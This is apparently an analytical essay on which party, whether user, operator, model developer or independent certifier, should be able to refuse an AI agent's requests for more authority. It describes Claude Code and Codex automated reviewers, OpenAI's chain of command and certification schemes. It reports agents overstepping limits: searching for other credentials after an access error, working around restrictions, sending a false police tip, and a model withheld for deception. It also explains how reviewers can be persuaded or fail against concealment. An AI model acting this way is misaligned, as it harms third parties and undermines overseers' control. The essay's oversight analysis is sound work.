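In one test, an agent was helping to reconstruct the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs failed because software packages were missing. The agent diagnosed the fault, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, so the approvals caused little delay. But the platform's developers chose the test cases, and most users so far have been the developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

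Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to "autopilot". They say they would first need evidence that agents can carry it out reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the platform asks the user after a failed run whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, though they had no answers to evaluate when they wrote. Requiring such evidence is a better standard than loosening rules simply because nothing has gone wrong yet, as many operators do.

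Unlike Entra, the platform runs agents under the user's own identity, so they can do everything the user can, subject to the approval rules, but never more. Kiro went wrong because it could do everything its user could. The platform's arrangement is reasonable for a scientist with an ordinary account but dangerous for an engineer with special permissions, who should give the agent a separate identity with fewer permissions.

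Administrators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use centrally managed settings to make its automated reviewer the default for everyone, choose a different default, or turn the reviewer off. They can also add their own hard denies to the built-in ones. When Anthropic made the reviewer the default on its smaller plans in August 2026, it left it optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Garner Health used the managed settings to turn on the reviewer for all 550 employees.

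Whether turning the reviewer off is the cautious choice for an administrator depends on which mode employees will use instead. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Running the reviewer also suspends the broadest standing rules that users have written for shell commands, and those rules take effect again when an employee switches to another mode. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

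Users can switch modes, so an operator who wants a refusal to hold in every mode should also remove the permission from the account the agent uses.

### Permissions that change after the review

Critics of operator control can point out that a review covers only the permissions an agent has at the time. If the agent keeps failing at a task three months later, an engineer might fix the problem by adding a permission to a configuration file, without asking the approver, because nobody thinks of the change as a request for more authority.

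Templates make the problem worse. Microsoft explains that in Entra, a permission granted to a blueprint can pass automatically to every agent made from it. If the South American sales assistant needs to read customer contracts and an administrator adds that permission to the blueprint, the other four assistants may get it too. The administrator has technically consented, but may have been thinking of only one agent.

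The remedy is to treat each change to the file as a separate request and send it to the same approver. The scientific platform that Thareja and colleagues describe keeps its deployment settings in a version-controlled repository, which records each change and lets colleagues review it. Expiry dates eventually end even a forgotten grant made through an access package, but a direct grant may have no end date. Operators should therefore periodically compare each agent's actual permissions with the approved list and remove any that nobody can explain.

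These measures take discipline, and many companies will not keep them up. That is a good reason to demand better records from operators, but it does little to strengthen the end user's claim to the veto, because an employee using the agent is even less likely than the operator to notice a changed line in a file.

### Firms without a reviewer

The argument for the operator assumes a company with a security team, a head of payroll and somebody to write policies. A firm with four employees has none of these. The person who wants the agent to have more access is probably the one who would approve it, and the same few people would handle every stage of a three-stage approval.

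Such a firm can still give the agent read-only access wherever that is enough, set an end date on any other access, and leave payments and deletions to a person. None of this takes specialist knowledge, and it would prevent many of the worst outcomes. The firm could also pay an outside IT contractor to approve the rare request for broader access, although a contractor may not know the business well enough to tell whether the agent needs it.

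More elaborate controls can cost money. Microsoft says Entra's reports on risky identities require one of its premium licences. Central control of connections is also of little use to a firm without an identity provider. Most small firms will probably keep an agent's default settings, so their protection will depend on their suppliers' choices about which permissions the platform blocks and which mode the agent starts in.

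## The case for the model developer

A small firm that keeps its agent's default settings gives part of the veto to whoever wrote them, often the company that trained the model. This can help the firm. PocketOS learned what an agent might do with a stray access token only after losing its database. A model developer sees similar mistakes in its own offices and in many customers' sessions, and can act on them before they affect another firm.

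Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a log of such incidents inside the company. In one, an agent hit an access error partway through a task and searched the computer's settings and files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An operator who had never seen an agent do this would have little reason to write a rule against it.

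Developers can also see how people weaken their own protections. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used the company's coding agent, Codex, let it run any command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. When a developer closes such a gap in its product, every customer gets the fix.

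This matters most when the operator is careless, because the agent's users usually have no say in how the operator set it up. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists granting cloud permissions among the actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks by default. A company that had never thought about cloud roles would therefore have had some protection in the billing case.

A developer can train the model to hold back, put a reviewer between the model and its tools, or decline to release the model. These vetoes differ in how reliably they stop the agent and in whether the user or operator can undo them.

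### Limits trained into the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour the company trains its models towards. It centres on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on its models, so the table lists the developer level under the operator.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it |
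|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI only |
| Developer | The operator | OpenAI |
| User | The end user | The operator or OpenAI |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Anyone above, even by implication |

The model should gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with higher-level instructions or that a later instruction at the same level replaces. Text from websites, files and tools has no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but not full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the operator outranks the student.

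The most important rule on requests for more authority is at root level. It requires the agent and the user to share a clear understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend, which data it may use and when it must stop and ask. For example, an agent booking a business trip to London would first confirm the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit. If the task would exceed the agreed limits, the agent must seek approval, even if it thinks going further would be in the user's interest. It may not acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise this.

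OpenAI has therefore made the duty to ask a requirement that no customer can remove, while leaving most of the answers to the user and the operator. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company limits its own say because training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The document also concedes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. This division has lasted so far. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rule on agreed limits to September 2025 and list no change to the chain of command in the August 2026 revision.

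A model may not follow the limits it was trained to keep. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new situations.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

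Anthropic judged the impact of these actions to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's Spec does not govern Claude, so the report is not direct evidence of how well the chain of command works. It does show that the company that knows Claude best decided not to rely on training alone. The delay also weakens the claim that developers spot problems early, since Anthropic was running these models itself.

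### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode places a second model, called a classifier, between Claude and its tools. Recent versions of Claude Code start new sessions in this mode on every plan, unless the user or operator has chosen otherwise or the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for health data.

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's or operator's rules, which usually decide the outcome by allowing the action, forbidding it or making Claude ask. It then allows most actions that only read information, along with edits to files in the project folder, which people can review later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

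The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions, and Claude's actions other than simple lookups, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the contents because outsiders may have planted instructions in them.

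Anthropic tried letting the classifier also read Claude's messages and the results of its actions, but this made it worse at spotting overeager behaviour. A version that was given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. If the user never gave a job number, the version Anthropic chose still cannot tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

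The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but let through a few dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked.

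Anthropic divides the classifier's prohibitions into hard and soft denials. A hard denial, such as the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders, applies whatever the user has said. A soft denial applies unless there is a written exception or the user has specifically described the action. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. By the same logic, a request for read-only billing access does not authorise an administrator's role.

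Users can also add restrictions during a conversation. If someone tells Claude not to publish any changes yet, the classifier blocks attempts to publish until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier may stop enforcing it if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, so a guarantee requires a permanent rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Customers cannot change these thresholds. If the classifier returns no decision, the action does not run.

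Unattended sessions have no user to return to. Anthropic originally ended such a session when it reached the threshold, but its current documentation says that the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few mistaken blocks, but it also lets an overeager agent keep trying when nobody is there to stop it.

The classifier also checks any task Claude is about to hand to a sub-agent, because at that point the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. Inside the sub-agent, Claude's instructions look like the user's, so anything Claude asked for would seem authorised.

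### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that has the same purpose but covers fewer actions. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can act without asking. The reviewer is a separate agent that considers only requests that would otherwise go to a person, and most of these are requests to act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

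One argument against letting the agent judge its own requests is that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions beyond reading and editing project files | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
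| The agent's messages to the user | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible, though its private reasoning is not |
| Results of earlier actions | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible where relevant |
| Repeated refusals | Return to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex's current turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | A specific instruction clears a soft denial | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again |

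OpenAI's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, although it rarely does. In the billing case, it might have looked up what the administrative role permitted. The reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier, but it also reads the agent's own account of what it is doing, and reading such accounts made Anthropic's classifier less reliable. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

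### Whose veto the reviewer exercises

The developer builds the reviewer, writes its default rules and usually chooses the model behind it. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its own servers, after which new sessions start with manual approval. This control is a reason to think the veto belongs to the developer.

But the reviewer mostly checks whether the user authorised the action, and a user who disagrees can often overrule it. A user can take a Claude Code session out of auto mode with one keypress. Customers can even remove the built-in hard denial, which forbids sending private data to outsiders, by writing their own list of hard denials and leaving out the entry that keeps Anthropic's defaults.

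Auto mode's refusals are meant to bind the agent, and its classifier blocks Claude's attempts to operate Claude Code's own controls. They bind the user only if the operator has arranged it. An operator can forbid an action in centrally managed settings, which block it before the classifier is consulted and which employees cannot override. OpenAI acts as an operator in a similar way when it uses its own product. Its *Running Codex safely* shows company settings that turn on Auto-review and require Codex to stay in a sandbox, and another company could choose the same settings.

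An automated reviewer therefore usually exercises the user's veto, or the operator's if the operator has locked the settings. Auto-review comes closer to giving the developer its own veto, because OpenAI's default policy can refuse an action even after the user has approved it. But enterprises and individual users can customise that policy, so this veto also depends partly on their consent.

The developer keeps the power to interpret vague instructions. When Anthropic examined cases in which its classifier had let a dangerous action through, it found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not mention a force push, but the classifier might treat it as permission for one. Anthropic's instructions for interpreting consent are the same for every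 customer, and they affect how much authority agents receive, even though each decision is supposed to follow the user's wishes.

### Keeping a model from everyone

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

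This is probably the best argument for a developer's veto. If a model does not check back, the user and the operator never receive a request they could refuse. If it deceives people, they cannot trust its description of what it would do. OpenAI had the test results before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it could protect every customer with a single refusal that no user or operator could switch off.

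OpenAI had taken a milder step with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and released it on 3 September with stronger protections. In both cases, OpenAI measured the model against a standard it had written.

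Withholding a model is too broad a veto for ordinary requests. It denies the model to careful hospitals and careless start-ups alike, and it blocks requests to read invoices along with requests to delete them. A developer that hosts a released model can also suspend it later. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep a way to switch off, slow or suspend the models they run, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Suspension would interrupt every business using the model, so developers would probably reserve it for emergencies.

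### What the developer cannot see or control

The most practical objection is that the developer lacks local knowledge. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the customer's systems. By default, the classifier treats only the folder and code repository in use as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own cloud storage. Operators can correct this by describing their systems in ordinary sentences, as they would to a new engineer. The classifier's decisions then improve, but they depend on the operator's knowledge.

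Robb's objection to sharing his address depended on his own circumstances, so a description of a company's servers would not have helped him. A developer should therefore refuse outright only actions that would be wrong almost everywhere, such as sending stolen credentials to a stranger. In other cases, it should make sure the agent asks someone who knows the situation.

A developer's mistakes also spread further than an operator's, because a bad default can affect every customer who has not changed it, not just one operator's users. Gradual releases reduce this risk, as when Anthropic gave its Enterprise customers extra time before changing their default. The agent and its reviewer often come from the same company and may share blind spots, but operators can keep fixed prohibitions that do not depend on any model's judgement.

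Another worry is that a few companies would decide what counts as permission for a large share of the world's agents, while earning more as people use agents more. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* argues that a reassuring public Spec would be "cold comfort" if OpenAI trained its internal models on a different one. OpenAI answers that its most basic principles apply to all deployments, and that the public Spec is consistent with the behaviour it intends even where it omits details. Outsiders would struggle to check this for a model they cannot use.

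Publishing the rules still helps because critics can examine them and point out bad changes, even though they cannot block those changes. OpenAI has made the policy for Codex's reviewer public, and Anthropic lets users print the classifier's default rules.

The developer's veto is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight release in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The following month, OpenAI released two such models for teams that wanted to run and customise them on their own infrastructure.

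Before publishing a model's weights, the developer can train limits into the model or decide not to release it. Afterwards, the developer cannot suspend copies running on other people's computers, and operators can weaken the limits with further training. Operators also decide whether to use an automated reviewer. A careless operator can therefore avoid the developer's veto by choosing an open-weight model, and that operator's users would then need a third party to protect them.

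## The case for an independent party

The user, the operator and the model developer all tend to gain when an agent gets more authority. The user finishes the task sooner, the operator saves on wages, and the developer usually earns more as the agent does more work. All three can also lose from a mistake, but part of the damage may fall on people who had no say. For example, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who had never chosen to deal with it. An auditor, certifier or regulator could refuse a request on behalf of such people, because it does not profit from the agent's work.

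Customers' choices do little to protect bystanders. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a public registry for AI agents, argues that market pressure works only where people can choose whom they deal with. A business can refuse to trade with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian has no say in whether an AI-operated vehicle uses the same street. Even businesses may prefer not to check agents closely, since checks cost money, slow transactions and can drive away customers.

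### What an outsider can decide in advance

An outsider is badly placed to judge individual requests as they arrive. In the billing case, an outside auditor would not have known that the person only wanted to read invoices. People at an outside firm also could not have answered the hundreds of requests in OpenAI's Codex sample without delaying the work. The firm could run its own automated reviewer, but that reviewer would have only the information the operator chose to send.

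An independent party can more usefully set the limits within which others decide. It can certify a maximum level of authority for the agent, approve some types of expansion in advance, require a new review when the agent crosses a threshold, and suspend the certificate if something goes wrong.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, develop the idea of a certified ceiling. They define five levels of autonomy by how much the user takes part. At the lowest, the user directs the work and the agent helps when asked. At level four, the user only approves consequential actions and clears obstacles, and at level five the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and environment.

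To get a certificate for an agent, the company that built it would submit a working copy to a government agency, a nonprofit or a private certifier, along with evidence that the agent does not exceed the level claimed. The certifier would then run private tests and issue the certificate or send the agent back. Giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, would invalidate the certificate until the company renewed it. The certifier would therefore have a say over new tools without seeing any individual request.

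Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent on a set of tasks with a person on standby, and increasing the person's involvement until the agent reaches the pass mark. This method needs more work because it measures how much help an agent needs, and an agent that needs no help can still take too much authority. Claude could have "succeeded" at the billing task by using the administrative role. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a better standard, under which a certifier also checks whether the agent stayed within its authorised limits and left a reviewable record.

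*Delegation Rights* also proposes certifying agents task by task. An agent certified to compare products could not buy one, and an agent certified to summarise messages could not send them. Agents would have to meet a higher standard to take action than to handle information, and a higher one still if the action was irreversible, involved a lot of money, had legal effects or could harm third parties. These are sensible points to require a fresh review.

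*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes that an agent's certificate could be suspended like a professional licence. The platform running the agent would continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the certificate. Unusual behaviour would trigger a new assessment, and a safety incident could lead to emergency revocation, after which no new contract could include the agent. The proposal still lacks a formal suspension procedure, including rules for what a suspended agent should do with unfinished work. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records, for example, could itself cause damage.

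A certifier's suspension also needs someone to enforce it. If the operator can keep running the agent and every website still accepts it, the suspension doesn't restrict the agent. Service owners, insurers or marketplace operators would have to refuse agents without a valid certificate, or the law would have to forbid their use.

### Licensed verifiers, registries and insurers

Some proposals would give government a role in choosing the outsiders. One is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large developers would hire these organisations to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Virginia has enacted a law requiring officials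 to study a similar system. Licensing would let the government remove a verifier that approved everything, whereas a developer that hired such a verifier would have little reason to drop it.

A registry of agents would make it easier to identify which agent a refusal applies to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording each agent separately and linking it to its holder. An auditor could then check whether a particular agent stayed within the limits set for it. Certifying a company's management system under the international standard ISO 42001 shows only how the company governs its agents in general, so a company with excellent procedures could still run one agent with far too much access.

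A registrar that only keeps a list cannot veto much. It gains that power if others require agents to register. For example, a bank might refuse payments from an unlisted agent.

Insurers have a more direct reason to refuse, since they pay when an insured agent causes a loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that they may require independent evaluation as a condition of cover. An insurer could, for example, refuse to cover any payment above $10,000 that the agent made without a person's approval. The operator could still raise the agent's limit, but the larger payments would be uninsured. Such conditions affect only operators that want insurance, and insurers have little reason to prevent harm that nobody can claim for.

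### How the US regulator approves changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Ordinarily a maker needs separate authorisation for each significant change, which is awkward for AI software that the maker may want to retrain as new data arrive. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a "predetermined change control plan" lets the maker introduce pre-approved changes without asking the FDA again.

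A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application to sell a device, so the FDA considers the product and its future changes together. Ropes & Gray (2024) considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024, and the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

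Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. It expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner and wants to retrain the software on the new images. Its plan would describe this change, the images the company will collect, and how it will keep the test images separate from the training images. The plan would also set a target the new version must meet, perhaps finding at least 95 of every 100 tumours with no more false alarms than before. It would list risks, such as worse results on older scanners, and explain how the tests would detect them.

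If the FDA authorises the plan and the retrained version finds 96 tumours in every 100 without extra false alarms, the company can release it. A version that finds only 93 fails the agreed test, so the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to diagnose broken ribs too, it needs a new authorisation, however well the software performs, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

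A similar plan could work for the billing agent. Its operator might ask a certifier to pre-approve read-only roles on more accounts. The operator would first have to run the agent through several hundred sample tasks and show that it never chose a role that could change anything. A cloud engineer would still decide on each account. A request for administrative control would fall outside the plan and go back to the certifier.

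The comparison has limits. The scan software does one task, and doctors can check its answers against biopsies. An agent's work is much more varied, so a few hundred sample tasks would miss many of the situations it meets. The maker also runs the agreed tests itself, so the regulator has to rely on the maker's honesty and records. The FDA's arrangement is strong because the agency can refuse to let the maker sell the device, which gives makers good reason to accept its limits.

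### What today's outsiders can refuse

The main US schemes for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) give outsiders much less power. Illinois went furthest in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to assess its compliance and internal controls.

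The auditor's report must explain any failures to comply and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to send a redacted copy to two state bodies and publish it with a summary. DLA Piper points out that the developer makes the redactions and no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

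SB 315 has one condition that can keep a frontier model out of Illinois, which is that its developer must have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement mostly identifies the company and its contacts, so this condition does not give the auditor a veto. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident. An agent that gave out Robb's address would fall far below that threshold.

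The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is more relevant to agents' authority. It says that companies should prevent their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An internal team checks the company's controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

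Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. They have promised minimum internal standards for their controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Auditors can tell the board that an agent has too much access, but only the company can remove that access. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

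The federal government also reviews models but has chosen not to require approval. Fortune (2026) reported that the executive order behind the review expressly rules out mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents themselves, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls for risks such as unauthorised actions, and involves an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained the first insurance policy backed by the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. A company that fails the assessment can therefore lose insurance cover or customers, but it can still run the agent.

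A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the framework does not define "AI agent", so the company selling the agent decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. An agent could pass with access to a calendar and later be sold with access to customers' email as well. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data the auditor examined.

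| Scheme | What the outsider examines | What the outsider can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer's compliance and internal controls | Nothing directly, though the state can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Whether the company's safety controls work | Nothing, because the company decides how to respond |
| AIUC-1 | One agent, within a scope its seller chooses | A certificate, and insurance that depends on it |
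| FDA change plan | A medical device and its planned changes | Permission to sell the device or to make significant changes outside the plan |

### Delay and thin knowledge

Annual audits are slow compared with the pace at which AI companies release models. OpenAI had planned to leave only about a month between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, so a report on the first model could be out of date before anyone read it. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois has at least allowed time for those methods to improve, since its audits start a year after most of the law takes effect.

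Quarterly tests help a little, but advance approval helps more because it lets a company make routine changes immediately and wait only for unusual ones. The wait will annoy people, but it is easier to justify for an agent asking to move customers' money than for one asking to read another calendar.

Certifiers will also know less than operators about how a business works. A certifier may test an agent on invented accounts and never learn that one customer's "test" database holds real patients' records. So it should certify only that the agent kept within stated limits under stated conditions, not that it is safe everywhere. The operator should still be able to refuse anything the certifier allows. Certifiers can then concentrate on permissions that would be dangerous in almost any company, such as the power to create new administrators.

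### Who pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the company hires its own auditor. AIUC-1 works the same way, and Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may promise fast, easy audits. AIUC also writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose dependence on fees from the companies they rated helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

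AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This is a fair point, and most auditors have no such exposure. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the losses would affect AIUC's commissions, and a company that earns commission probably loses less on a bad risk than one that pays the claims. The losses may also come years after the certification fee is paid. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. A buyer comparing agents built on rival models would want to know this, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

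The accord has no rules on such conflicts. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on the quality of the work. Her firm sells AI audits and was the first accredited to audit for AIUC-1, so it would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. Her argument is still right, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

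Evaluators also face pressure when developers control their access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. A legal right of access would remove that reason, and SB 315 partly provides one by requiring that auditors get all the material they need.

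The more thorough remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. A public body could collect fees from all large developers, keep a list of qualified firms and assign them at random. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular company. In Illinois, the agency can already divide the cost of running the law among large developers. It could collect audit fees in the same way, although the law does not currently provide for this.

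Good evidence for this approach comes from environmental auditing. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unclear. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an agent. But a second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the agent, and auditors who knew this would have reason to be careful.

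### Capture and excessive caution

Pooled fees would not prevent capture, in which a regulator or certifier gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers or may hope to. Large companies might even welcome strict certification requirements that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. It would help to publish the reasons for each decision and to limit direct moves between a certifier and the companies it certifies. Cheaper assessments for low-risk agents would keep small firms in the market.

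A certifier can also be too strict. It does not profit from the agent's work, which is the main argument for giving it a veto, but it therefore loses nothing when a useful agent stays idle. People will blame it if it approves an agent that causes a disaster, but few will notice the work lost to a needless refusal. Certifiers should therefore have to give reasons, decide by a fixed date and face appeals. If a certifier misses its deadline, the company should get a refund and a quick hearing, while the agent keeps its existing authority.

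## The case for dividing the veto by kind of request

Each of the four parties judges some requests well and others badly, so it may be a mistake to give one party the whole veto. Several researchers who study delegation to agents share this view. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats low-stakes and high-stakes work differently. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would get sensitive access only for the duration of the task, with approval from a person or a third party where appropriate. An agent might also have to consult an outside verifier before passing work to another agent, because it could be good at the task but a poor judge of other agents.

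Some government guidance also divides the decisions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has an organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Users may then add limits, such as requiring the agent to ask before any purchase above a certain amount. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones.

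The two main ways to divide the veto are to let any party refuse any request or to name one decider for each kind of request.

### The overlap rule

If every party can refuse, the agent may do only what all of them allow. Its authority is the overlap of four sets of permitted actions:

authority = user ∩ operator ∩ developer ∩ independent party

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". Adding another party can shrink the agent's authority but never enlarge it. The table applies the rule to the billing agent, with invented answers.

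| Request | User | Operator | Developer | Independent party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices for one day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read invoices for three months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read payroll records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Buy a reporting add-on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Take full administrative control | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |

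For time and money, the lowest limit applies. If the operator allows 30 days and nobody else sets a shorter period, the agent gets 30 days. The user's approval of administrative control does no harm because three other parties refuse it.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, calls this "all-of" authority and gives the example of a purchase that needs the requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and money released by the finance department. Under the alternative, "any-of" authority, one qualified person is enough. Besanson makes all-of the default because an agent that silently assumed any-of would act without the consent of people entitled to object. If the parties' permissions don't overlap, the work stops.

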